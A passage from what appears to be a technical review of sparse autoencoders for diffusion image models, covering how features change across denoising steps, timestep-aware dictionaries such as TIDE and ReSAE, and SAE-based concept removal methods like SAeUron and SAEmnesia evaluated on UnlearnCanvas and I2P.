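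Small changes can also add up. If each step permanently replaced 3% of the active features, consecutive steps would always share 97% of their features, but 44% of the original features would be gone after 19 steps. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) found this kind of drift in SDXL, using one dictionary for all four main blocks and all 50 steps. For each of 340 cases, they compared the five features that best represented a concept at later steps with the top five at the first step. The average overlap in down.2.1 fell from 0.746 to 0.485 over the run, and it also fell in the other three blocks.

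### Adding a feature for only part of the run

Since the one-step features work in SDXL, researchers can add the same direction at different denoising steps and see what it does. Surkov and colleagues did this in 25-step runs on pictures of a pirate and a cat, using seven features they describe as "evil", cartoon, ear, beard, fur, tiger texture and giraffe pattern.

In one series, the edit began at step 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 and continued to the end. Later starts preserved more of the original picture, but this is hard to interpret on its own because they also meant fewer edited steps. The other series avoided that problem by editing only five steps at a time: 0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20 or 20–25.

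In these short windows, features from up.0.1, such as the tiger texture, took effect later than features from down.2.1, such as the cartoon feature. This fits the finding that layout comes before surface appearance, and a mismatch between dictionaries can't explain the difference here. However, the only evidence is example images, with no scores and few features per block, and the strengths varied between features and pictures.

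The cartoon feature in SDXL is in down.2.1, where edits take effect relatively early, while the one in Stable Diffusion 1.4 is at the bottleneck and changed the style only in the middle of the run. The models and blocks differ, so there is no reason to expect every "cartoon" feature to follow the same schedule.

### The same direction with a different effect

A short calculation shows how a direction can stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose a researcher adds a direction f to a block's update at step t. The later layers turn this into a change in the predicted noise. For a small edit, that change is roughly

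Jₜ f

where the matrix Jₜ describes how the later layers respond to small changes at that block. This response depends on the noise level and on everything else in the network at that moment, including the prompt and the half-finished picture. According to the formula given earlier for the clean latent, (zₜ − σₜ ε_θ) / αₜ, the estimate of the finished image then changes by

−(σₜ / αₜ) · Jₜ f

The direction f is the same at every step, but both other factors change. Near the start, α might be 0.14 and σ 0.99, so σ/α is about 7. Near the end, α might be 0.995 and σ 0.10, so σ/α is about 0.1. The same change in the predicted noise therefore shifts the estimated image about 70 times as much near the start as near the end. Later steps can undo an early shift, so the effect on the finished image need not differ by that much.

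The ratio accounts for how large the effect is, and Jₜ accounts for what kind of effect it is. In the first steps, the latent contains hardly any shapes, so a push towards "cartoon" can affect which shapes form. In the middle steps, the shapes are already there, and the same push mostly affects how the network draws them. In the last steps, it can change little except texture. Lei and Yao derive a similar expression for their SDXL dictionary and conclude that a shared dictionary gives each feature a common identity across steps and blocks, but that the feature's effect still depends on the context.

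Even the separate dictionaries for Stable Diffusion 1.4 may share some directions. The cartoon feature is number 1722 in all three, which would be very unlikely if the numbering were unrelated. Most likely, training started from the same random weights each time and this feature ended up with a similar role. Tinaz and colleagues do not report how similar the three directions are, though this would be easy to check.

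### Is style really decided later?

Results from experiments without SAEs are more complicated. Sammani and colleagues started each image with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and switched at a chosen step to a prompt with an added concept, such as "a realistic photo of an old person". A vision-language model judged whether the concept was visible in the finished image. They tried about 800 combinations of concept and context in five models, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 Dev.

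Style, colour, weather and time of day had to be added to the prompt early, while a person's age or gender could be added as late as the middle of the run. In the Stable Diffusion 1.4 experiment, however, early style edits failed and middle ones worked. This difference may come from how long each intervention lasts. An early prompt switch stays in place for all the remaining steps, whereas an early feature edit stops at the end of its stage, and the roughly 30 remaining steps under the original prompt can then restore the usual look.

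The standards of success also differ. One required the vision-language model to recognise the new style, while the other, used for the feature edits, required only a rise in CLIP similarity. An edit in the middle stage could easily meet only the second standard, by making a photograph slightly more like a cartoon without turning it into one.

*Not All Steps Matter* (Bandara, Kumari and Cheung, 2026) reports findings that fit both results. The researchers measured how much adding a concept to the prompt changed the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4's cross-attention layers at each of 30 steps. They used 12 objects, 12 styles and 12 sensitive subjects such as nudity and weapons. The effect faded over the run in all three groups, fastest for the sensitive subjects and slowest for the styles, and the order was the same in SDXL. A style seems to need an early start and then continued support. Because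 the measurement was averaged over all positions, it can't show when the layout forms.

The timing also depends on the model and the scene. Sammani and colleagues found that concepts had to enter the denoising process earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, which are trained with a newer method called rectified flow, than in the older diffusion models. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, also had to enter earlier than usual. The stage boundaries found in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are therefore a poor guide to exactly when to edit an image in another model.

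### Do blocks replace steps in a one-step model?

Yuxin Zhang and co-authors found that ordinary diffusion models form the layout first, then the content, and then material and style. Surkov and colleagues cite this finding and suggest that SDXL Turbo goes through a similar progression across its layers instead of over the denoising steps, since its blocks seem to run from composition to style.

The similarity is real, but "instead" is doubtful because ordinary SDXL appears to have both orders at once. It has the same composition and style blocks, and in the short-window experiments, features from these blocks took effect at different times in a 25-step run. Lei and Yao found the same pattern without editing anything, by following features for trains, benches, horses and aeroplanes over 50 steps. Features in down.2.1 were active early and then faded, while those in up.0.1 appeared later.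 Most concepts were still most active in down.2.1, but that block's share of the activity generally fell during the run.

Bandara and colleagues report a compatible result for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attention heads that contributed most to objects were mainly at the bottleneck, while those that contributed most to styles were both there and on the enlarging side. So style tends to come later in the run and later in the network. The simplest explanation for SDXL Turbo is that its blocks kept the roles they had in SDXL when distillation removed most of the denoising steps.

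Few-step models also tend to settle layout before detail. SDXL Turbo produces roughly the same layout in one step as in four, so the extra steps mostly refine what the first one made. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar order in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer that fixes the composition and the identity of objects early and refines colour and texture later. The paper's distillation method uses this order. It trains the first step to follow the original model's early steps, which preserves variety, and trains the remaining steps for image quality.

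Some of the order across blocks could also come from each block's place in the sequence, which affects how far an edit spreads. Running SDXL and SDXL Turbo on the same prompts and starting noise would test the stronger claim that depth takes the place of time. If it does, the update of down.2.1 in SDXL Turbo's single pass should resemble that block's early updates in SDXL, and the update of up.0.1 should resemble that block's late updates in SDXL.

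## Can one dictionary describe the whole denoising process?

A single dictionary can describe the activations of every denoising step fairly well, but it shows less clearly when something entered the picture, because most of what the network represents at one step is still there at the next. A feature for a dog, for example, is likely to stay active from the moment the dog appears until the end of the run. Researchers have tried four designs for handling time. The design affects whether they can follow a feature from step to step and whether they can tell when it starts to matter.

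### Four ways to handle time

| Design | What makes up one feature | Main weakness for studying time |
|---|---|---|
| A separate SAE for each timestep | A direction and an activation at one timestep | The feature has no counterpart at other timesteps |
| One SAE shared by all timesteps | One direction, with a new activation at each timestep | The direction can't change |
| A shared SAE that also receives the timestep | The same, but the encoder adjusts to the noise level | The direction still can't change |
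| One SAE trained on whole runs | A direction for each timestep, with one activation for the whole run | The time course can't differ between images |

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs, so they had to match features between dictionaries. Cywiński and Deja avoided this by training one SAE on activations from all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without giving it the timestep. They then measured how strongly each feature responds to a concept at each step. The SAE also worked in 100-step runs, which cover the same range of noise levels in smaller increments. Surkov and colleagues also used one dictionary throughout longer runs, but they trained it only on data from one-step runs, which have a single timestep.

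A shared dictionary can mislead researchers if the network changes how it represents a concept during denoising. Suppose the direction for a dog is (1, 0) early in the run and (0.6, 0.8) late. A shared SAE may represent this with two features, one fading while the other grows, and a researcher might conclude that one concept had replaced another. This could partly explain the drift that Lei and Yao found in a concept's top features.

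An SAE trained on whole runs can represent such a change, because each feature has its own direction at every timestep. But each feature has only one activation per run, so it follows the same course in every image and only its strength varies. If a collar appears on the dog early in one picture and late in another, the dictionary needs two collar features. The encoder also needs the complete run, so this design can't monitor an image during generation.

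### How TIDE uses the timestep

In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE for each of the 28 layers of the diffusion transformer PixArt-α, and gave each SAE the timestep as an input. For training data, they added noise to 80,000 captioned pictures from an existing collection, rather than generating images, and recorded the activations as PixArt-α processed the noisy pictures.

Before encoding an activation vector x, TIDE rescales and shifts each of its entries by amounts that depend on the timestep t:

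x_mod = x · (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

A small network computes the scale and the shift. Its starting weights come from the part of PixArt-α that adjusts the generator's own activations to the noise level. For a feature with encoder weights w, the value that competes for a place in the top k is then, leaving aside the learned offset,

w · [x · (1 + scale(t))] + w · shift(t)

The second term is the same for every image at a given timestep, so it raises or lowers the feature's chance of being active at that noise level. Lei and Yao do this more directly in their SDXL dictionary by adding a learned number for each feature and timestep. TIDE's published decoder does not depend on the timestep, so a feature adds the same direction at every step.

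Huang and colleagues list "progressive sparsity scheduling" among their training strategies, but the published details include no schedule. In the preprint of *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) describe a penalty that accompanies TopK and pulls the measured sparsity S towards a target. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty is

- ½ (S − S_target)² if the gap between S and the target is at most δ,
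- δ |S − S_target| − ½ δ² if the gap is larger.

The pull grows with the gap until the gap reaches δ, then stays constant, so an SAE that starts far from the target doesn't receive extreme corrections. Moving the target during training would produce a progressive schedule, but the preprint doesn't describe this.

Another term in the same loss, ‖F_t − F_{t+1}‖², penalises differences between neighbouring timesteps. If F stands for the feature activations, as it seems to, training itself makes them change smoothly. A smooth time course in TIDE would therefore be weak evidence about the generator.

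### Reconstruction and image quality

The standard TIDE dictionary has 73,728 features and a sparsity of 5%. Taken literally, that figure means almost 3,700 features are active at each position, compared with 10 in the standard SDXL Turbo dictionaries. Having that many active features makes accurate reconstruction much easier, but there are too many for a person to read through.

The table gives averages over the 28 layers. The new images are 500 held-out pictures from the same collection.

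| SAE | Positions used per image | Squared error, training images | Squared error, new images | Cosine similarity, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | All | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain | 1 in 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | All | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE | 1 in 16 | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

Adding the timestep reduced the error on new images by 17% to 19%. Training on a random sixteenth of each image's positions affected cosine similarity more than adding the timestep did. The error on new images is three to five times the training error in every row, so 80,000 images may have been too few for dictionaries of this size.

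Huang and colleagues inserted the SAE into the generator to test its effect on the images. They measured FID, where lower is better, and how well the images followed the prompt, for example whether objects had the right colours. Each cell below gives FID and then the colour score, where higher is better.

| Generator | Unaltered | With a plain SAE | With TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 7.30 / 0.688 | 7.93 / 0.602 | 7.45 / 0.647 |
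| SDXL | 8.24 / 0.638 | 8.44 / 0.583 | 8.38 / 0.607 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 10.09 / 0.612 | 10.18 / 0.489 | 10.13 / 0.549 |

TIDE does less damage than the plain SAE in all three generators. Much of the damage doesn't show up in FID, though, because FID compares whole sets of images and can miss a red cup that should have been blue. In FLUX.1 Dev, TIDE hardly changes FID but lowers the colour score by a tenth.

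The choice of layer made a bigger difference than the timestep. In PixArt-α, FID with TIDE was 10.49 at layer 4, 8.92 at layer 10 and 7.34 at layer 28, the last layer. The worse FID at layer 4 doesn't show that early layers are harder to describe, because an error there passes through 24 more layers. At layer 27, the plain SAE had a better FID than TIDE (7.34 against 7.64), but TIDE did better on five of the six prompt-following scores.

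### Class, semantic and 3D features

Huang and colleagues report features at three levels. Their "class" features link a kind of thing to its parts, such as an eagle to its beak, or the Rococo style to houses, windows and doors. The "semantic" features locate a detail, such as the beak. The "3D" features correspond to "far", "near" and "shadow".

To find features for a concept, the researchers collected 1,000 images that contained it, averaged their representations in the penultimate layer, and looked for the image positions that best matched the average. The results are reasonable evidence that PixArt-α represents beaks and distance in some form, but weaker evidence about individual features. An average over thousands of features needn't correspond to any single one, and the original activations might produce similar matches without an SAE. "Far" and "near" are also hard to separate from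 blur, size and height in the frame. The evidence consists of example images, with no specificity score like the one for SDXL Turbo.

To edit images, Huang and colleagues changed the features in the penultimate layer and then rescaled the resulting vector to its original length, so that only its direction changed. Erasing or reversing the strongest features removed Rococo ornament from a house. Scaling features taken from a target image made a boy look gradually older, and replacing all the features changed a building's shape and orientation. They acknowledge that the edits work less well than specialised methods in complex scenes, and suspect that sparsity limits what the SAE can express.

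The TIDE paper measures success only for making unsafe images safe. On I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced them 17.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% with TIDE. Kim and Ghadiyaram's text-encoder SAE did slightly better, at 0.42%. TIDE also made the images less realistic, raising FID from 16.40 to 19.72.

### Does the encoder need the timestep?

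In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested the same kind of adjustment in four-step runs of FLUX.1 Schnell. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, and trained them with and without the timestep.

Leaving out the timestep made almost no difference for image tokens. At layer 12, the error was 0.287 both with the timestep (192 active features) and without it (202). For text tokens, leaving it out roughly doubled the error at layer 6, from 0.0088 to 0.0174. At layer 12, the transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. Mazur and colleagues don't explain why text tokens depend on the timestep so much more.

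Lei and Yao also found that the timestep had only a small effect in SDXL. They picked a concept's top ten features using one part of the run, then again using another part. The overlap between the two selections was 0.735 with the timestep and 0.720 without it. The timestep therefore seems to bring at most a modest gain for image activations.

Averaged over the four blocks, their shared dictionary explained 60% of the variance. The separate SDXL Turbo dictionaries explained 51%, although together they have nearly four times as many weights. But Lei and Yao measured those dictionaries on one-step runs, so the two figures come from different activations.

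### Recording only what changes

Yeung and colleagues trained their residualized temporal SAE (ReSAE) on whole runs, after removing what a simple model could predict from the previous step. They worked at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and kept six of the 50 steps, evenly spaced from nearly pure noise to the finished image. At each grid position, the method works as follows:

1. Take the six activation vectors. For every entry, subtract its mean at that timestep and divide by its standard deviation. Call the results a₀ to a₅.
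2. Fit a linear model that predicts each vector from the one before: aᵢ ≈ Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ.
3. Compute the residual, which is the part that the prediction misses: rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ).
4. Join the first activation and the five residuals into one long vector, (a₀, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄, r₅), and standardise it again so that no part dominates the loss.
5. Train one SAE on these long vectors.
6. To follow a feature through the run, convert its direction back. If the direction has the parts u₀ to u₅ after undoing the scaling of step 4, the corresponding activation directions are φ₀ = u₀ and φᵢ = Wᵢ φᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ.

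Each long vector has 6 × 1,280 = 7,680 numbers. The main dictionary has 3,840 features, with an average of 50 active per run at each position. The linear models alone explain 67% of the variance in the five later activations, so an SAE would mostly find content from the previous step there.

To see what the residuals do, suppose an activation has two numbers, one for a dog and one for its collar, and the linear model multiplies both by 0.9. The dog is present from the first step, and the collar appears at the second.

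| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | (10, 0) | (9, 4) |
| Input to ReSAE | (10, 0) | (9, 4) − 0.9 × (10, 0) = (0, 4) |

In the raw activations, the dog appears in both blocks, so a dog feature needs a direction with nonzero entries in both. In ReSAE's input, the dog appears only in the first block and the collar only in the second. Step 6 recovers the dog's direction at both denoising steps, which is (1, 0) at the first and 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0) at the second.

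The example also shows why training on raw activations favours early content. Omitting the dog would add 10² + 9² = 181 to the squared error, while omitting the collar would add 4² = 16. With residuals, omitting the dog would add 100, and omitting the collar would still add 16. In a six-step run, content present from the beginning adds to the raw loss six times, while content that appears at the last step adds to it only once.

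### The same data with a different error measure

Yeung and colleagues prove that training on residuals is equivalent to training on the raw run with a different measure of error. Let e be the difference between the standardised activations of the whole run and their reconstruction. An ordinary SAE minimises eᵀe, apart from rescaling. ReSAE minimises

eᵀ (Lᵀ Σ⁻² L) e

where L is the matrix that subtracts the predictions and Σ contains the standard deviations from step 4. L has an inverse, so the residuals contain exactly the same information as the activations. Only the errors that training treats as serious are different.

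In the single-number example again, with the 0.9 model and no rescaling, suppose the reconstruction is off by 1 at the first step and by 0.9 at the second. The raw squared error is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, but the ReSAE error is only 1, because the second error is just the first carried forward by the model (0.9 × 1). If the errors are 1 and −0.9, the raw squared error is still 1.81, but the ReSAE error is 1² + (−0.9 − 0.9)² = 4.24, because the reconstruction now contains a change that never happened.

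The drawback is a less accurate reconstruction of the activations. ReSAE explained 47% of their variance, compared with 58% for an SAE trained on the same runs without residuals. ReSAE did better on the residuals, explaining 31% of their variance, compared with 18% for the other SAE.

To see when each feature acts, Yeung and colleagues calculated a temporal profile, which shows how the feature's unpredicted change was divided among the five transitions between recorded steps. In ReSAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their profile on a single transition, compared with 4% without residuals. Part of that gap comes from the measure, because the profile uses the same linear model as ReSAE's training. When they used plain differences between neighbouring steps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%. ReSAE also had more late features, with 21% peaking at one of the last two transitions,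 compared with 3% without residuals.

### Finding when the prompt changed

A feature that peaks at one transition should help show when something new entered a run. Yeung and colleagues tested this with 290 of the RIEBench prompt pairs. They switched each image from the original prompt to the edited one at step 9, 19, 29 or 39, which gave 1,160 cases. They compared each run with one that kept the original prompt, and took the five features whose activations changed most in the region of the edited object. They added up those features' profiles, weighting larger changes more heavily, and chose the first transition where the total reached half its maximum.

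This identified the right transition in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. Without residuals, the score was also 25%, because the method chose the first transition in nearly every case. As a check, the researchers used the edited prompt from the beginning, and ReSAE correctly chose the first transition for 260 of the 290 pairs.

The 60% figure depends somewhat on how one chooses and combines the features. In the analysis Yeung and colleagues specified in advance, a classifier chose the five features, and the highest point of their combined profile counted as the answer. This answer was correct in only 36% of cases, compared with 25% without residuals. Five features also gave almost no information about the kind of edit the new prompt made.

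They then trained a classifier to use the feature changes to find the switch, which allowed a comparison with the other designs. The separate SAEs in this table also used residuals, unlike those of Tinaz and colleagues.

| | ReSAE | Whole runs, no residuals | Separate SAEs on residuals | One shared SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, activations | 47% | 58% | 44% | 53% |
| Variance explained, residuals | 31% | 18% | 33% | 20% |
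| Switch found, all features | 45% | 31% | 63% | 35% |
| Switch found, five features | 40% | 33% | 42% | 32% |

Separate SAEs did best when all features were used, because each feature belongs to one timestep, so knowing which features changed largely reveals when the change happened. With five features, they did about as well as ReSAE. Separate SAEs are therefore the better choice for someone who only wants to know when a change happened. ReSAE's advantage is that the same feature can also be followed through the rest of the run.

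Its lead over the version without residuals also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 15,360 features instead of 3,840, the classifier found the switch in 35% of cases with residuals and 33% without, a difference within the margin of error. Doubling the number of timesteps covered would make the SAE four times as large, because the input would double in length and the dictionary would have to double to stay in proportion.

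### ReSAE against a TIDE-style dictionary

Yeung and colleagues also compared ReSAE with a TIDE-style SAE on DiT-XL/2, the largest of Peebles and Xie's diffusion transformers. The two SAEs had the same number of weights and explained similar shares of the activations' variance (59% for ReSAE, 57% for the TIDE-style one). DiT-XL/2 takes a class label instead of a prompt, so in each of 1,500 runs the researchers switched the label at one of three steps. Random guessing would identify the step correctly a third of the time.

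With five features, the classifier found the switch in 62% of cases using ReSAE and 54% using the TIDE-style SAE. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%. But an early switch changes the activations more than a late one, so the size of the change largely reveals when the switch happened. A classifier given only this size was right in about 85% of cases with ReSAE and 90% with the TIDE-style SAE, better than with all the features of either SAE.

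When Yeung and colleagues removed the size information, the two SAEs did equally well with five features, but ReSAE still led by 27 percentage points with all features. This lead is the best evidence that ReSAE records timing in the identity of the features that change, not just in the size of the changes. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, with one training run per SAE.

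## Can features be used to remove unwanted concepts?

A company that runs an image generator may want it to stop producing nudity, or pictures in the style of a particular artist. Retraining the model on cleaned data is usually too expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, most of which fine-tune the generator or rewrite some of its weights. With an SAE, they can instead suppress the concept's features each time the generator runs, without changing the weights. This works very well for a fixed list of artistic styles and less well for objects. For styles absent from the SAE's training data, it works only about half the time.

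### How SAeUron finds and suppresses a concept

The best-known method is SAeUron, which Cywiński and Deja built for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It uses the two SAEs described earlier, one on a block that matters for objects and the other on a block that matters for styles, both trained on all 50 denoising steps. The training images came from 80 simple prompts for each of 20 objects. Each prompt was used once unchanged and once with each of 50 styles added, for a total of 81,600 prompts. Each SAE has 20,480 features, with an average of 32 active at a position, and recovers about 80% of the variance.

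To remove a concept such as bears, the method works as follows:

1. Generate images with and without bears, and average each feature's activation over each group, separately for every denoising step.
2. Score each feature by its share of all activation in the bear images minus its share in the others. (RIEBench ranks features in the same way.)
3. Keep only the features with the very highest scores. This leaves one feature per step for a style and an average of 1.9 for an object.
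4. During generation, find the positions where a kept feature's activation s is above its average over all the images. There, replace s with γ · μ · s, where μ is the feature's average activation in bear images and γ is a negative number.
5. Decode the result and pass it to the next block.

If μ is 0.5, s is 2 and γ is −5, the new activation is −5 × 0.5 × 2 = −5, so the edit pushes the bear feature well below zero rather than just cancelling it. Cywiński and Deja used γ = −1 for all styles but tuned it separately for each object, with values ranging from −1 to −30.

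### Results on UnlearnCanvas

UnlearnCanvas is a benchmark with the same 20 objects and 50 styles, and it comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned to draw them. The table gives three scores, in per cent, computed by image classifiers. The first is the share of images in which the classifier no longer recognises the removed concept. The second is its accuracy on the remaining concepts of the same kind (if a style was removed, the other 49 styles), and the third is its accuracy on the other kind (in this case, the objects).

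| Method | What it changes | Removing styles | Removing objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Fine-tunes the generator | 98.6 / 81.0 / 94.0 | 92.2 / 55.8 / 44.2 |
| UCE | Rewrites cross-attention weights | 98.4 / 60.2 / 47.7 | 94.3 / 39.4 / 34.7 |
| SalUn | Fine-tunes selected weights | 86.3 / 90.4 / 95.1 | 86.9 / 96.4 / 99.6 |
| SPM | Adds small adapters | 60.9 / 92.4 / 84.3 | 71.3 / 90.8 / 81.7 |
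| SAeUron | Edits activations | 96.8 / 98.7 / 98.1 | 84.2 / 90.1 / 76.8 |

SAeUron has clearly the best average score for removing styles, 97.9%, in a comparison with nine earlier methods. UCE removes slightly more but ruins much of what should remain. For objects, SAeUron comes second with 83.7%, well behind SalUn's 94.3%. Averaged over both tasks, SalUn is slightly ahead, at 92.4% against SAeUron's 90.8%.

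The SAE also has the advantage, which it wouldn't have in practice, of training on exactly the 70 concepts it is tested on, though with different prompts. Its dictionary of 20,480 features has ample room for each of them. Cywiński and Deja tested how much this matters by training an SAE on only 25 of the styles. It removed those styles in 99.8% of images but the 25 unseen styles in only 51.0%. When the target was an unseen style, accuracy on the remaining styles also fell, from 99.2% to 67.4%, probably because the best available feature for an unseen style partly represents something else.

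Running the SAE slows generation by about 10%, according to Cywiński and Deja. In a later measurement with different software and hardware settings, the slowdown was 2.6%. Either slowdown is small for someone who generates a few pictures. The same SAE also works for every concept on the list, whereas most fine-tuning methods need a new model for each one.

### Tying each concept to one feature

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEmnesia* that unsupervised training often spreads one concept over several features. To remove the concept, a researcher then has to find the right combination of features, some of which may also belong to other concepts. The average was 1.9 features per object, but SAeUron needed 205 to suppress nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

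SAEmnesia, first released in September 2025, starts from an ordinary trained SAE and assigns each concept to the feature that scores highest for it. Further training then strengthens the link. Whenever the prompt mentions the concept, the loss includes

−log σ(v)

where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At v = 0 this penalty is 0.69, and at v = 4 it is only 0.02, so training pushes the feature to be strongly active. A second term discourages object features from being active together with style features, and a third keeps activations sparse in general.

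On object removal in UnlearnCanvas, SAEmnesia averaged 91.5%, compared with 82.3% when Cassano and colleagues ran SAeUron's released code. It removed the target object more often (94.7% against 87.2%) and preserved styles better (88.5% against 74.1%). SalUn scored higher on objects, but SAEmnesia had the highest average across object and style removal, at 94.9%. SAEmnesia performed almost the same as SAeUron on style removal, since one feature per style was already enough.

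The labels take almost no effort to obtain, because they come from the prompts, and SAeUron also needs similar information to score features. However, each training step takes 385 milliseconds instead of 71, and the researcher has to list the concepts in advance. Unseen styles are still hard to remove. The removal rate is 53.1%, compared with 50.7% for SAeUron in the same test. The prompt labels are also crude because they apply to every position in an image. The loss therefore rewards the bear feature even for being active on the sky behind the bear.

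In return, SAEmnesia takes much less tuning. It searches only 7 strengths per concept, while SAeUron searches 210 combinations of those strengths with 30 possible numbers of features. One feature isn't always enough, though. A nudity detector found 743 exposed body parts in the pictures the unaltered generator made from I2P, the prompt set also used to test TIDE. It found 18 with SAeUron, 47 with one SAEmnesia feature and 9 with two. Cassano and colleagues used two because the training prompts had described nude men and nude women separately.

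### Changing what the generator is told

Concept Steerers, the text-encoder method of Kim and Ghadiyaram, acts before the image network starts. A user describes the unwanted concept in words, the SAE encodes the description, and the method adds the decoded features to the encoded prompt:

new prompt encoding = old encoding + λ · (sum of the concept's features, each times its activation)

With λ = −0.5, this subtracts half of the concept. The generator receives a different description but processes it as usual. The added vector also depends only on the unwanted concept, so every prompt gets the same change whether or not it contains that concept, whereas SAeUron changes only the positions where the concept's features are active.

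In Kim and Ghadiyaram's test on I2P, the share of images containing nudity fell from 17.8% to 0.36%. This result calls for some caution because they trained the SAE on these prompts and chose λ by its results on them. Negative prompting, a much simpler method, did nearly as well, reducing the share to 0.74%. It replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a description of the unwanted content.

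Steering seems to have little effect on harmless pictures. In a study with 50 safe images, 22 volunteers chose the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%. CLIP similarity to ordinary prompts fell from 31.3 to 30.8. The method adds 0.14 seconds to a three-second generation. However, it can't restrict a change to one part of the picture, and strong settings sometimes altered other details, such as the design of a bench in a winter scene.

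### Searching a dictionary more cheaply

All of these methods have to match a concept to features. SAeUron does so by generating and scoring many images, while *ESSI* (Baker, 2026) proposes a search that works without this step. The search uses SDXL Turbo in a single denoising step with the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues released, and works mainly on down.2.1.

For each concept, ESSI needs 25 images and an automatic outline of the object in each. It ranks features with SAeUron's score but counts only activations inside the outlines, so that backgrounds don't affect the ranking. It then looks for the smallest set of top-ranked features that lets a simple classifier distinguish positions on the object from positions off it, with at least 95% of the accuracy possible using all features. To set the edit's strength, it trains a second classifier on the original activations and picks the weakest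 edit after which this classifier recognises at most 5% of the object's positions.

Baker retrained the UnlearnCanvas classifiers on SDXL Turbo images and compared the methods on the 20 objects. The first column gives the share of images from which the object disappeared, and the second gives the accuracy on the other objects. The last column gives the approximate computation per concept, in quadrillions of operations.

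| Features chosen by | Strength chosen by | Object removed | Other objects kept | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | Generating images | 93.7% | 98.3% | 250 |
| ESSI | Generating images | 82.7% | 99.5% | 31 |
| ESSI | Classifier | 67.6% | 99.0% | 0.03 |

ESSI's headline saving of about 9,000 times applies to the last row, where the object is still recognisable in a third of the images. With a proper search for the strength, ESSI does much better but saves only a factor of eight. Two older feature-selection methods that Baker adapted from other work needed about as little computation and, with the classifier choosing the strength, worked almost as well. The saving therefore comes mainly from replacing generated images with classifiers, and less from how ESSI ranks features.

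Baker also used the selected features to add objects to pictures, a test that most work on removal leaves out. Adding an object is useful evidence that the features represent it, since an edit can make an object disappear simply by damaging that part of the picture. ESSI's features with the image-based strength did best, by a small margin.

The results for SDXL Turbo are much better than those in the *SAEmnesia* paper, where an unsupervised SAE for the same generator removed objects in only 13.9% of images. Cassano and colleagues call their test preliminary, and they used classifiers trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The classifiers may not fully explain the gap, because Baker found that the original object classifier was still right on 91% of a sample of SDXL Turbo images. Results also depend on the block. In Baker's tests, the average of SAeUron's two scores was 96% in down.2.1 and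 94% in up.0.0, but only 80% in up.0.1, the block associated with colour and texture.

### Removal with a general-purpose dictionary

SAeUron trained its SAEs on little except the benchmark's own concepts. Xu and colleagues tried a similar edit with their D-Scope dictionaries, which they had trained on a broad range of prompts. For each of ten styles, they chose one feature and suppressed it in SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. As a control, they suppressed the feature for a different style.

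The classifier stopped recognising the target style in 53.8% of images from SANA-Sprint and 44.0% from Nitro-1-PixArt. With the wrong feature, the figures were 3.5% and 1.2%, the same as the classifier's failure rates on unedited pictures, so the effect is specific to the chosen feature. These are the best results among 15 dictionaries per generator that kept at least 90% accuracy on other styles and on objects. Xu and colleagues chose them using the same data, so a fresh test would probably give somewhat lower numbers.

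Success was almost all-or-nothing within each style, which the averages don't show. In SANA-Sprint, suppression worked on every image in the Mosaic, Pencil Drawing and Van Gogh styles but on only 2.5% of those in Neon Lines. In Nitro-1-PixArt, it worked on 90% of the Neon Lines images and 32.5% of the Mosaic ones. Apparently, only some styles depend on a single feature, and which ones do varies with the generator or the dictionary. Even when suppression worked, visible traces of the old style, such as its brushwork, sometimes remained.

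A feature can also detect unwanted content without any editing. Xu and colleagues used 77 labelled images to find the SANA-Sprint feature that best separated nude from non-nude pictures, then tested it on 118 new images, including difficult cases such as swimwear and bare limbs. Its AUROC on the test was 0.980, which means that when a nude picture was paired with a non-nude one, the feature was more active in the nude picture 98% of the time.

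This result is less impressive because the feature might respond to the prompt rather than the picture. The test set had 40 images from prompts for nudity, and people labelled 35 of the test images as nude. If all 35 came from those prompts, a detector based only on whether the prompt was for nudity would score between 0.97 and 0.98. Maps of where the feature is active do show it on exposed bodies, but a better test would need many images that don't match their prompts.

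### What happens to related concepts?

The average score over the other concepts can stay high even when one of them is badly damaged. If removing dogs also ruined every image of a cat but left the other 18 objects intact, the score for retained objects would still be 94.7%. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) identifies features shared between concepts as a key cause of this interference and proposes training the SAE to separate concepts.

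Sparse autoencoders can fail to separate cats from dogs. In SAeUron, the same feature was the most active one for both animals at 10 denoising steps. Cassano and colleagues found the same number for the version of SAEmnesia behind their main results, even though SAEmnesia is meant to give each concept its own feature. Its loss discourages overlap between objects and styles, but not between different objects. In a version trained from scratch, the number of shared steps fell to 3.

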